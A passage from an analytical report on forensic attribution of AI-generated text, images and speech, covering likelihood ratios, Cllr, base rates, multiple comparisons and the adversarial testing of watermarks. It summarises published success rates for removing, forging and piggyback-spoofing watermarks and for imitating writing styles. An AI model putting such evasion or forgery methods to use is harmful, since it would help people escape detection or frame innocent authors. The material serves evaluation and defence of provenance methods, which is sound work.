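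This is persuasive for a trial with other evidence, but less so for a newspaper that plans to accuse a writer based on a single likelihood ratio of 3. A Cllr below 1 also doesn't show that the evidence is worth the time it takes to explain to a jury. And in a small test, a system may score 0.95 by luck when its long-run value is above 1. The threshold identifies systems that are worse than no evidence, but people still have to decide how much evidence an accusation needs.

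Even a well-calibrated system can produce a suspicious result in a given case. If the validation ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case produced a ratio of 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, perhaps that the test recordings came from the wrong population. They would accept a ratio just outside the range. The ratio of 22,000 for the text that scored 14 would fail this check, although an accuser might present it as the strongest evidence in the case.

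### The dispute over human experts

Linguists still do most forensic speaker comparison by listening to recordings and measuring features of the speech, according to *From understanding to justifying*. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, argue that this method can't be separated from the analyst, who decides which features to examine, which stretches of speech to measure and whether a difference matters. Validating each feature separately would be an enormous task and would still leave the analyst's final judgement untested. They therefore propose testing the analyst's competence.

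Their example was a mock case with one pair of recordings, which Brown and two other researchers chose from nine candidates as suitably difficult. In one recording, a man reported a crime to a police call handler, and in the other, a man asked a car dealership about buying a car. One recording came over a telephone line and the other from a distant microphone. Kirchhübel concluded that there was moderately strong support for a single speaker. Foulkes analysed the recordings before reading her report and found moderate support. The same man was speaking in both recordings, so both conclusions were right. The exercise cost the small firm that ran it about 5% of its annual turnover.

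The detailed review could reveal poor measurements or careless reasoning, which a count of right answers might miss. But someone guessing would also have been right half the time. Because the two recordings were of the same man, the test could not show how often the analyst would wrongly match two different people, which is the error that matters most to an innocent suspect.

Morrison objected in a letter, *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023). Kirchhübel and colleagues replied in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, where they quote Morrison as suggesting that a practical test might use "upper tens of speakers to lower hundreds of speakers". By their account, Morrison also wanted the field to replace the human method with automatic systems supervised by people.

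They replied that one comparison takes an analyst at least ten hours, so 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker tests would take 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. A new kind of case could require another round of tests. They added that many recordings are too poor for automatic systems, so abandoning the human method would leave many cases unanalysed. They also said that the single pair was only one part of a portfolio that analysts would build over their careers, and that the consensus was never meant to cover judgements that do not come from statistical models.

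They are right about the scope of the consensus, and a portfolio would be better than a single test. But although the cost of testing explains why the error rate is unknown, the error rate is still necessary. Kirchhübel and colleagues doubt that practitioners could afford even one small test a year. An analyst who took one every year for 30 years, with different speakers in half of the tests, would have only 15 chances to make a false match. Getting all 15 right would not rule out a false positive rate of 18%.

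Ten analysts could split 200 comparisons and each finish in five weeks, but this would measure their average performance, and the Ames firearms study showed that a few examiners can make most of the mistakes. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator accepts likelihood ratios based on experience but notes that they are "less easily tested" than ratios based on data and statistical models.

The argument that validation takes too much work is weak for AI text. A program can score thousands of texts overnight. Even a linguist who claims to recognise M's prose by eye could judge 200 texts in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each.

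Neither side has won over the whole profession. Researchers have continued to validate automatic systems. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* describes tests of one that Aston University's Forensic Data Science Laboratory is developing with other laboratories. Earlier, between 2016 and 2019, several teams tested different systems on the same recordings, which reflected the conditions of a real case. This makes Cllr values comparable, since a low value may otherwise mean only that the recordings were easy. But the US Organization of Scientific Area Committees still accepts a variety of methods, including analysis by ear, in a guide to speaker recognition (OSAC (2023)).

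In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization added parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting to ISO 21043, its standard for every branch of forensic science. The standard is too general to replace detailed rules for validating a voice comparison.

### Likelihood ratios for deepfake images

*Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* applies the approach to face-swapped images. The researchers computed 2,048 features of each image, scored their similarity to the average for real images, and modelled the scores for real and fake images with kernel density estimation. On the test images, Cllr was 0.0202 before a further calibration step and 0.0128 after it.

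These values are very low, but the test was narrow. The images were frames from 49 real and 49 fake videos, and all the fakes involved Nicolas Cage's face. The test set had 156 pairs of each kind, and frames from the same video are not independent tests. The figure of 0.0128 is a fair guide to results on new images only if the researchers fitted the last calibration step on images outside the test set.

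The study also falls short of the consensus on typicality, because its score measures only how far an image is from the average real one. A badly lit but genuine photograph and a face swap could be equally far from that average, and they would then receive the same likelihood ratio. A better score would also measure how closely the image resembles known fakes and how common its features are in genuine photographs taken in similar conditions.

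The researchers limited the ratios to a range with an upper end of about 3 million. A test with 156 fakes is too small to show that a score is 3 million times more likely to come from a real image than from a fake. If some test images received equally extreme ratios, checking whether a case's ratio is within the validated range would not reveal this problem.

### Likelihood ratios for synthetic speech

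Research on synthetic speech has gone further in adopting these measures. *Calibrating neural networks for synthetic speech detection* (2024) introduced a way to convert a detector's scores into likelihood ratios. The international competition ASVspoof 5 included Cllr among its measures, according to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024).

Negroni and colleagues showed how much depends on the calibration data. They trained five small classifiers, each to recognise one flaw in synthetic speech, such as jumps in pitch or an unnaturally smooth sound. They converted each classifier's score into a likelihood ratio and added the logarithms, which is correct if the five pieces of evidence are independent. They then calibrated the system in four ways and tested it on the same recordings each time:

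| Fake speech used for calibration | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Real speech altered to imitate each flaw | Above 1 |
| Selected fakes from a 2015 collection | Above 1 |
| Selected fakes from a 2019 collection, different for each classifier | Above 1 |
| The same 2019 fakes, pooled for all classifiers | 0.638 at best |

With three of the four calibration sets, the likelihood ratios were worse than having no evidence. Pooling the 2019 fakes fixed this, and 50 examples of each kind were enough. But the test recordings came from another part of the same 2019 collection, so the result of 0.638 may not hold for newer speech generators. When the researchers applied the system to more recent recordings, some of the classifiers wrongly detected flaws in genuine speech.

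In *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used features from voice comparison. They cloned six people's voices with two commercial services and compared the resonant frequencies of individual vowels in real and cloned speech. The vowel in "good" worked best for every speaker, with an average Cllr between 0.21 and 0.44. Overall pitch was nearly useless, with values between 0.86 and 0.97.

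They made the same comparison between two sets of genuine recordings of each speaker. Cllr for the vowel in "good" was between 0.51 and 0.71, so the method could partly tell one genuine session from another. The lower values for clones suggest that cloning changes the vowel more than the passage of time does. But some of the difference between real and cloned speech could come from ordinary variation between recordings. A useful further test would count how often the method labels a new genuine session as cloned.

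Yang and colleagues call a Cllr below 0.4 good, one between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and anything higher weak. These labels help describe the results, but under the consensus, a Cllr of 0.7 is not a reason to reject a well-calibrated system. Yang and colleagues also caution that their Cllr reflects how uncertain the system is about whether speech is real, whereas in speaker comparison it measures the strength of evidence.

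### Authorship and attribution to a named model

Likelihood ratios are well established in research on human authorship. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 review by van Lierop and colleagues in which every study of writing style used Cllr. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) combines measurements of style with embeddings and evaluates the results with Cllr and Tippett plots. Both papers concern whether two texts have the same author, and the same procedure would work if the author were a model.

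No published study appears to have validated attribution to a named AI model in this way. The work on images and speech above concerns whether content is real or fake. *Towards Explainable Spoofed Speech Attribution and Detection* (2025) notes that a real-or-fake score is of limited use for finding more detail, such as which system generated a recording. Studies that do name a model usually report accuracy or error rates. Radvand and colleagues, for instance, proved limits on the error rates of their tests but did not turn the results into calibrated likelihood ratios.

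*Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) is the nearest equivalent to voice comparison. Its method tests whether a disputed recording came from the same speech generator as a set of reference samples, and it can do this for generators that were not in its training data. The paper also examines the effects of different speakers, languages and processing. Calibrating the scores and reporting Cllr for each of those conditions would meet most of the requirements in the consensus.

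Existing accuracy figures suggest roughly what such a validation might find. With Modarres and colleagues' eight-family classifier, a verdict for M has a likelihood ratio of about 31 if the errors are evenly spread, and a verdict for another model has one of about 0.19. For Llama 3.1 70B against Llama 3.3 70B, the ratios are about 2 and 0.5. The table shows the Cllr that follows from these figures, including the Cllr if an examiner used the ratios for unrelated families in a dispute between the two Llamas.

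| Ratios based on | Actual alternative to M | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated families | Unrelated family | 0.45 |
| The two Llamas | The other Llama | 0.92 |
| Unrelated families | The other Llama | 1.38 |

The first two rows assume perfect calibration, and a method that used the full score instead of a verdict could do better. The classifier performs the same in the third row as in the second, but the examiner reports a ratio of 31 for evidence that supports a ratio of only 2. An average Cllr of 1.38 means a court would be better off ignoring the evidence.

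## Base rates and the probability that the named source is right

Bayes' theorem, which combines a likelihood ratio with a base rate, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}.$$

The prior odds describe the claim before the test result and the posterior odds describe it afterwards.

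Suppose a university uses a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.90/0.01, or 90. If AI wrote one essay in ten, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, so the flag is right about 91% of the time. If AI wrote one essay in a thousand, the posterior odds are 90 to 999, and a flag is right only about 8% of the time.

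| Share of essays by AI | Chance that AI wrote a flagged essay | Chance that AI wrote an unflagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 9% |

By the same calculation, the university needs prior odds of at least 99/90 to be 99% sure after a flag, so other evidence must already make AI authorship slightly more likely than not.

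*Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* notes that odds convert to a probability only if the two propositions cover every possibility. Posterior odds of 10 to 1 for Claude over GPT don't mean that Claude probably wrote the essay, since a person may have written it.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The detector flags only 1% of human essays, but the chance that a flagged student is innocent also depends on what share of essays AI wrote. That chance is 9% if AI wrote one essay in ten, and 92% if AI wrote one in a thousand. A dean who concluded that it was 1% would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy, which here means confusing the probability of a flag if the student wrote the essay with the probability that the student wrote the essay if there is a flag.

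*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* gives an example from a doping case. A DNA scientist can estimate how probable the results would be if a urine sample came from the athlete's sister. But the results alone can't show how probable it is that the sample came from her, because that also depends on other facts, such as whether the athlete has a sister.

The student's lawyer could make the opposite mistake and call the flag worthless because most flagged essays are human. If AI wrote 10 of 10,000 essays, the detector flags about 9 of those and 100 human ones, so a flag raises the probability of AI authorship from 0.1% to 8%. Suppose the document history also shows that the whole essay was pasted in at once, and suppose this is 50 times as common for AI essays as for human ones. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises to 82%.

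### Who should supply the prior

Forensic scientists usually leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* argues that these odds depend on everything except the expert's evidence, so an expert who assessed them would be working outside their field. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value* points out that examiners also tend to know only what police and prosecutors tell them, which may be incomplete or slanted. If an examiner lets a confession influence their conclusion about a text, a jury that also hears the confession will count it twice.

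There is still a case for letting the examiner estimate the base rate. A detection company that has scanned thousands of essays from the same university may know more about it than anyone else involved, and a likelihood ratio reported alone invites the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2013) described the issue as contentious in *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*. In *Response to*, a letter about identifying missing persons, Budowle, Ge and colleagues (2012) objected to the view that a prior could rest on personal belief without data. Their objection is a good reason for examiners not to guess, and it applies to jurors too, although jurors have to reach a verdict anyway.

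Most accusations about AI text never reach a court, so a teacher, editor or prize jury has to estimate the prior. They often have useful evidence, such as how the student usually writes. But they may also be the accuser, and they too can count evidence twice. If a teacher checks an essay because it sounds like a chatbot, the detector may flag it for the same reason. The 1% false positive rate may also not hold for such essays if it was measured on ordinary student work.

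A sensible compromise is for the examiner to report the likelihood ratio with a table showing the probability that the named source is right at several base rates. Whoever decides the case can then choose a base rate and defend the choice.

### Searching many candidates

Now suppose the university wants to know *which* model wrote an essay, and runs a separate test for each of 50 models. Each test catches 90% of its own model's essays and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test wrongly flags a human essay is

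$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

*Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) applies the same formula to cut wires. To decide whether a tool cut a wire, an examiner slides the wire's marks along a test cut to find the best alignment. Even a 2 mm wire and a 15 mm blade with two edges require at least 15 separate comparisons. The researchers had no error rates for wires, so they pooled three studies of marks on firearms evidence and got a false-match rate of 2% per comparison. At that rate, 15 comparisons give a 26% chance of at least one false match, though the examiner reports a single conclusion. Vanderplas and colleagues want examiners who search a database to report how many items they searched, how many matches came back and how many they then examined by hand. An accuser who tested a text against 50 models should report the same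 figures.

The 39% figure would be too high if some of the models were related. If the 50 models belonged to ten families of five, and the tests within a family always gave false positives on the same texts, the chance of a false match would be about 10%. If errors were independent, keeping the overall chance of a false match to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 5,000 for each model. Confirming that rate would require testing about 15,000 texts per model without a false positive.

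A search also changes the prior for the model it picks out. Suppose only the test for model M is positive. If the student had access only to M, and there was a one-in-ten chance beforehand that M wrote the essay, the positive result raises that chance to 91%. If the same one-in-ten chance was spread evenly over 50 models, M started at 1 in 500, and the result raises its chance to only about 17%. The positive test is equally strong evidence in both cases, but in the second there was no particular reason to suspect M before the search.

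### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

A detector that is too weak to convict one student can still measure AI use across a university. If $\pi$ is the share of essays by AI, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then the detector flags a share $q = \pi d + (1-\pi)f$ of all essays. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

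If the university's detector flags 545 of 10,000 essays, then

$$\pi = \frac{0.0545 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 5\%.$$

AI therefore wrote about 500 essays. The detector caught 450 of them and wrongly flagged 95 human-written ones. The university can decide whether to change its exams without knowing which essays were wrongly flagged.

The correction can fail badly if the error rates don't fit the collection. If the detector had flagged only 0.8% of the essays, the formula would give an impossible share of −0.2%. That could be chance, or a sign that the false positive rate for these essays is below 1%. When AI use is rare, small errors in $f$ matter a great deal. If the true false positive rate is 3%, the 545 flags imply a share of 2.8% instead of 5%. Errors in $d$ also matter. If students mostly used AI to polish their own drafts, and the detector catches only 45% of those essays, the share is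 about 10%. When $d$ is close to $f$, the formula divides by a number near zero, so even tiny errors in the rates can cause very large errors in the estimated share.

### AI-written complaints in US courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram on 1,600 federal civil complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022. The share it flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

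They cite miss rates for Pangram of 0.5% to 3.8%, from the Chicago audit. With those rates and a false positive rate of 1 in 800, the corrected share for 2026 is between 18.0% and 18.6%, barely different from the 18% that Pangram flagged. Sampling error is larger, because 36 flags among 200 complaints are compatible with a share from about 13% to 24%. The largest uncertainty is whether the miss rates apply to complaints, since the audit measured them on passages that AI wrote from scratch, none of which were legal documents. If Pangram catches only half of the complaints that AI helped draft, the share is about 36%.

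Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers, and that paraphrasing reduced accuracy in one study from 70.3% to 4.6%. False flags would make the estimate too high, and missed paraphrases would make it too low. The older complaints largely resolve the concern about false flags for the sample as a whole. But Shah and Levy acknowledge that the archive contains too few complaints by people without lawyers, so the 1-in-800 rate may not hold for that group.

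*The New Pro Se* (2026) used a cruder measure, which combines evenness of sentence length, words typical of AI and variety of vocabulary. It calibrated the threshold on complaints from before AI and found a net increase in flagged federal complaints of 9.8%, or 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. The paper states that it does not try to prove that a particular person used AI. Attributing the increase to AI use also assumes that people's own style has stayed the same, but people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

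State courts handle nearly all US cases, and in November 2026 Stanford researchers published the first study of AI use in them. The researchers lacked legal text known to come from AI, so they built a benchmark called PhantomDocket, according to *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. PhantomDocket combines a set of controls with filings from a public database of cases in which judges had caught parties citing fictitious cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) puts the number of filings with fake citations at nearly 1,000.

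The ScoreMix method calibrates a detector's scores and estimates what share of complaints resemble the filings with fake citations more than filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases. According to Focal News, the share among people representing themselves in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and the share among complaints filed by lawyers was about a third in 2026.

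The researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Two invented settings show how this could happen if AI had helped draft exactly a third of them:

| Setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share flagged | Estimate if the false positive rate is off by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 29% | 0.5% | 10% | 31% (using 1.5%) |
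| Loose | 100% | 97% | 98% | 50% (using 96%) |

The correction recovers the figure of one third at either setting if the error rates are correct, but if they are slightly wrong, only the strict setting still gives a usable answer.

Filings with fake citations are excellent evidence of AI use, but they come from unusually careless users. A lawyer who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft may produce a complaint that looks little like these filings, so the true share could be higher than a third. The filings may also differ from ordinary complaints in other ways, because fake citations mostly occur in documents that argue from case law. The estimated rise is therefore more reliable than the estimated level, since a constant bias in the benchmark couldn't easily explain the same group's rise from 19% to 72% in two years.

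The 72% figure describes a group, so a judge who used it as the prior for one person without a lawyer would be basing most of the case against that person on what other people did. With that prior, a flag from the university's detector would raise the probability of AI use to 99.6%, and even if the detector did not flag the complaint, the probability would still be 21%.

### Why two detectors may count as one

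If a second detector with the same error rates also flags an essay, multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the detectors' results are independent, both for human essays and for AI ones. In that case the combined ratio is 8,100, and with a base rate of one in a thousand, the second flag raises the probability of AI authorship from 8% to 89%. If the detectors always agree, both flag 90% of AI essays and 1% of human essays, so the ratio is still 90 and the probability is still 8%.

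Real detectors usually fall somewhere in between. The ratio for two flags is

$$\text{LR}_{12} = \text{LR}_1 \times \frac{P(\text{2 flags} \mid \text{1 flags, AI})}{P(\text{2 flags} \mid \text{1 flags, human})},$$

where 1 and 2 are the detectors. Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the AI essays that the first one catches, and 40% of the human essays that the first one wrongly flags. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and the probability rises from 8% to 18%.

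Two detectors can miss the same AI-generated text, just as they can raise the same false alarms. According to Stanford HAI, Pangram and another detector, EditLens, each either failed on the filings with fake citations or needed extensive tuning. If neither flags a complaint as AI-generated, the second result may add little to the first.

To measure the combined evidence from two detectors, a tester can run both on the same texts of known origin and count how often each combination of results occurs for AI and human texts. These counts give a single likelihood ratio for each combination, which accounts for any errors the detectors share. The test must be large because shared false positives are rare. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only about one human essay in 10,000.

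## Testing against people who hide or fake the source

A student might disguise an essay written by a chatbot, or someone might try to discredit a rival by making the rival's writing look like a chatbot's. Testers measure ordinary error rates on texts that nobody has altered to deceive an examiner, so those rates don't cover either case. An adversarial test measures how often a method errs when someone is trying to fool it.

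### Two aims and two kinds of error

People who hide the true source raise the false negative rate. For example, a detector for M may miss an essay that M wrote and another model rewrote. Others raise the false positive rate by faking a source. If someone adds a developer's watermark to a real news photograph, the detector will attribute the photograph to that developer's model, and the photographer will appear to have faked it.

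A closed-set classifier must choose from a fixed list of sources, so hiding the true source from it leads it to name another. Every time the eight-family classifier of Modarres and colleagues misclassified a paraphrased text, it attributed the text to a model that had not written the original answer.

Most evaluations of watermarks measure only removal, although forgery can get an innocent person convicted, while removal mostly lets a guilty one escape. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, introduced the WaterPark benchmark, which tests watermarks against a dozen kinds of alteration. They chose removal because it can target any watermark and because it matters for disinformation, cheating and phishing. Removal is also easier to test, because the same rewriting tool works on any marked text, whereas a forger usually has to learn something about the particular watermark.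 Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, studied both removal and forgery, but their main removal experiment produced 26,096 texts, while their forgery experiment produced 800, all for one watermark.

### What an adversarial test has to state

A claim that a method is "robust" means little without a description of the attacker. A test report should give:

- the attacker's aim, such as removing a mark or forging one;
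- what the attacker knows about the method;
- what the attacker can use, such as the marked model, its token probabilities or the detector itself;
- the attacker's budget of queries, training examples, attempts and money;
- how much the content changed, and whether it is still usable;
- the false positive and false negative rates under each condition.

Li and colleagues showed why the change in content matters. They had an AI judge grade every altered text. On SynthID-Text, an attack that edited individual tokens removed the mark from 186 of 191 texts, but only 49 of the results passed the judge's quality threshold. Ordinary rewriting by a language model removed the mark from 178 of 192 texts, and 170 passed. A table of removals alone would rank the token edits first, although most of what they produced was too poor to hand in. (The experiment used the open-source version of SynthID-Text,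 not Google's own system.)

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an identifying mark that a developer builds into an image generator, which is usually called a watermark rather than a fingerprint. To weaken the mark with one kind of attack, an attacker had to lower the image's quality score by more than 3 decibels. A 3-decibel drop roughly doubles the average squared error in the image's pixels.

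Testers also need error rates for innocent changes. Liu and colleagues separate legitimate alterations from attempts to remove, forge or evade an identity signal, and paraphrasing appears in both groups. A student may paraphrase an essay to improve it or to disguise it, but only a student trying to disguise it has a reason to keep going until the mark is gone. Testers should put the human texts through the same paraphrasing, as Tamim and Khan did.

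### How often marks survive

In WaterPark, the attacker has samples of marked and unmarked text, but can't consult the detector or reproduce the watermark. The altered text must keep its meaning. Liang and colleagues set every detector to a false positive rate of 1% and counted how many marked texts it still caught. These are the results for summaries of research papers by Qwen2.5-14B:

| Alteration | SynthID-Text | KGW | Unigram |
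|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Typing errors | 32.1% | 22.2% | 93.0% |
| Light paraphrase | 65.4% | 66.7% | 97.6% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 49.8% | 48.5% | 87.7% |
| Translation into French and back | 23.2% | 22.2% | 92.1% |

With SynthID-Text and KGW, changing one word can also disturb the signal in the words after it. Unigram avoids this by using a fixed green list, which helps explain why it held up so well.

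A result for one model may not hold for another. After the same moderate paraphrase, the KGW watermark's detection rate was 85.8% on web text by OPT-1.3B, a small older model, and 33.4% on web text by Llama 3. Part of that gap existed before the attack, when the rates were 99.2% and 89.6%. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 3 tends to give its top choice for the next word a higher probability. The Unigram watermark's detection rate varied even more between models when they inserted a watermarked passage into human writing so that it made up a tenth of the total. The rate was 86% for Qwen, 13% for OPT and 2.5% for Llama 3. The Qwen figure is suspicious because it fell to 71% when the watermarked share rose to a quarter, which should have made detection easier.

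Stronger rewriting defeated every watermark Liang and colleagues tried it on. Each detector caught all of the texts at first, but fewer than 30% after ChatGPT had paraphrased them once. The researchers consider such an attacker largely outside their threat model, because a person with a model that good could use it to write the text in the first place. That is reasonable for a propagandist choosing a tool, but less so for a student who already has a watermarked essay and access to a second chatbot.

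### How well forgeries work

Li and colleagues tested two ways of forging the KGW watermark, with 100 texts at each of four settings. In the first, the attacker could query the watermarked model and see its token probabilities. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of these forgeries, and 47% to 64% were both accepted and of adequate quality. In the second, the attacker could do neither, and the detector accepted at most 1%. The attackers' budgets also differed, so access may not explain the whole gap, but a developer that hides token probabilities may be much harder to impersonate.

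The experiment also shows why a removal test can't replace a forgery test. When Li and colleagues used the approach behind the successful forgeries to remove marks, it removed none at two of the four settings. A tester who measured only removal would have considered the approach harmless at those settings.

Forgery rates can also change quickly. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the key nor the detector's threshold and has only 100 pairs of unmarked texts and marked paraphrases. Against one of six watermarks, 62% of the attacker's texts passed as marked while keeping their original meaning. An earlier approach reached about 6% with 10,000 examples. A test using only the earlier attack would have made this watermark look fairly safe because it covered only one kind of attacker.

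Neither study let the forger consult the detector. With a public detector, a forger could check each attempt and discard the failures, so even a 6% success rate could be enough. If attempts are independent, 50 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success. The EU code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, which makes this kind of trial and error harder.

In piggyback spoofing, a forger edits watermarked text but leaves enough of it unchanged for the watermark to survive. Suppose M writes safe instructions for taking a medicine, and someone raises the dose. Changing one number disturbs only a few tokens, so the mark survives and M appears to have recommended an overdose. Watermarks that survive editing are the most exposed to this attack. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*,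 propose adding a second, fragile mark that breaks when someone makes a visible change. Their detector can classify a text as intact, tampered with or unmarked. An innocent correction could also break the fragile mark, so a "tampered" result wouldn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

Attackers can also forge image watermarks. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes attacks that transfer a mark from an AI-generated image to a clean one, and others that generate a new image carrying the mark. One attack needs only a single marked image, so a developer can't prevent it by limiting how many images each customer generates.

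### Imitating a person's style

A forger could also imitate a writing style, but this seems harder than many people expect. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They used emails, text messages and tweets, and tried four kinds of prompt, from a single instruction to a process in which the model planned, drafted and voted on several versions. They then used six verification methods to compare the results with the person's genuine writing.

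Most of the calibrated likelihood ratios favoured a different author, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. One method usually gave ratios near 1, which favour neither the imitated author nor a different one. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, who tended to repeat their favourite phrases. Some methods may also have been detecting general signs of AI writing.

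That last comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. On emails, one method's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for genuine emails by other people. A rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so the rate for genuine emails was at most 59%. The method therefore attributed at least 41% of them to the wrong person.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models. Each model saw three product reviews by one of 100 authors and wrote a new review about a different kind of product. For five of the models, a style comparison accepted at most 2.5% of the imitations as the target author's work. On average, these five models' reviews were further from the target author's style than two different people's reviews are from each other.

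The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, and still contained 690 when the prompt told it not to copy. Two sets of the authors' own reviews had only 58 such matches. An examiner who relied on the style score alone would be fooled about a third of the time, but one who has the person's earlier writing can also search it for copied sentences.

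Both studies assumed an unskilled attacker who writes a prompt and accepts the result. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time at impersonating an author and up to 92% of the time at hiding an author's identity. Zeng and Nini also note that an attacker could fine-tune a model on the target's writing or use feedback from a verification method.

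Neither study tested whether one *model* can pass for another, which forging a model's fingerprint would require. Training might achieve this more easily than prompting, since Sun and colleagues' classifier did poorly at telling two models apart after both were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

### What forgery does to strong evidence

Suppose a detector finds the mark in 90% of M's texts and, by chance, in one in a million others. The likelihood ratio for a detected mark seems to be 0.90/0.000001, or 900,000. But the one-in-a-million figure assumes that nobody has forged the mark. If a share $q$ of texts from other sources carry a forged mark that the detector accepts, and $f$ is the rate of chance errors, then

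$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.90}{q + (1-q)f}.$$

The last column assumes that M wrote one in a thousand of the texts under examination.

| Texts from other sources with a forged mark | Likelihood ratio | Chance that M wrote a marked text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 450,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9% |

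If 1% of the alternatives carry forged marks, this detector, despite its low chance error rate, provides no stronger evidence than the university's, which wrongly flagged 1% of human essays. Lowering that rate to one in a billion would leave the ratio at 90. When forgeries are much more common than chance errors, the ratio is 0.90 divided by the share of forgeries.

The share of texts from other sources that carry a successfully forged mark, $q$, is the fraction of those texts on which someone attempts a forgery multiplied by the success rate of the attempts. If forgers try with 2% of the texts and half of their attempts succeed, $q$ is 1%. An adversarial test can measure only the success rate. The frequency of attempts depends on who had the motive, skill and opportunity.

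$q$ may be tiny for an essay that a student uploaded directly to the university, because the student gains nothing by adding M's mark and nobody else handled the file. It may be much larger for an anonymous leak that seems to show a minister using M to write a speech. If there is a one-in-five chance that the leaker would have forged the mark on a speech M did not write, the likelihood ratio is only 4.5, however small the p-value.

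### How little a missing mark proves

If nobody tampers with M's texts, the same detector finds no mark in 10% of them and in almost all texts from other sources. A missing mark is then about 10 times as likely if M did not write the text, which is useful evidence for someone accused of using M.

Paraphrasing a watermarked text makes a negative detector result much weaker evidence that the text was never marked. By WaterPark's figures for SynthID-Text, a negative result is about 500 times as likely for an unmarked text as for an unaltered marked one, but only about twice as likely as for a marked text that has been moderately paraphrased. A positive result loses less of its value. It is about 100 times as likely for an unaltered marked text as for an unmarked one, and still about 50 times as likely after the paraphrase.

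How much a missing mark proves therefore depends on how many of M's users try to remove the mark. Suppose that rewriting removes the mark as often as it did for Li and colleagues, in 178 of 192 cases, and that before the test there was a 50% chance that M wrote the text.

| Share of M's texts that users rewrite to remove the mark | M's texts without a detectable mark | Chance that M wrote an unmarked text |
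|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 16% |
| 50% | 52% | 34% |
| All | 93% | 48% |

In the last row, the test lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%. The share should describe people in the position of the accused. A novelist entering a competition that bans AI has a strong reason to rewrite M's prose, so an unmarked manuscript is weak evidence that they didn't use M. A shop that openly uses M to answer customers' emails has no such reason, so a missing mark on one of its replies is still fair evidence that an employee wrote it.

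## What courts ask of attribution evidence

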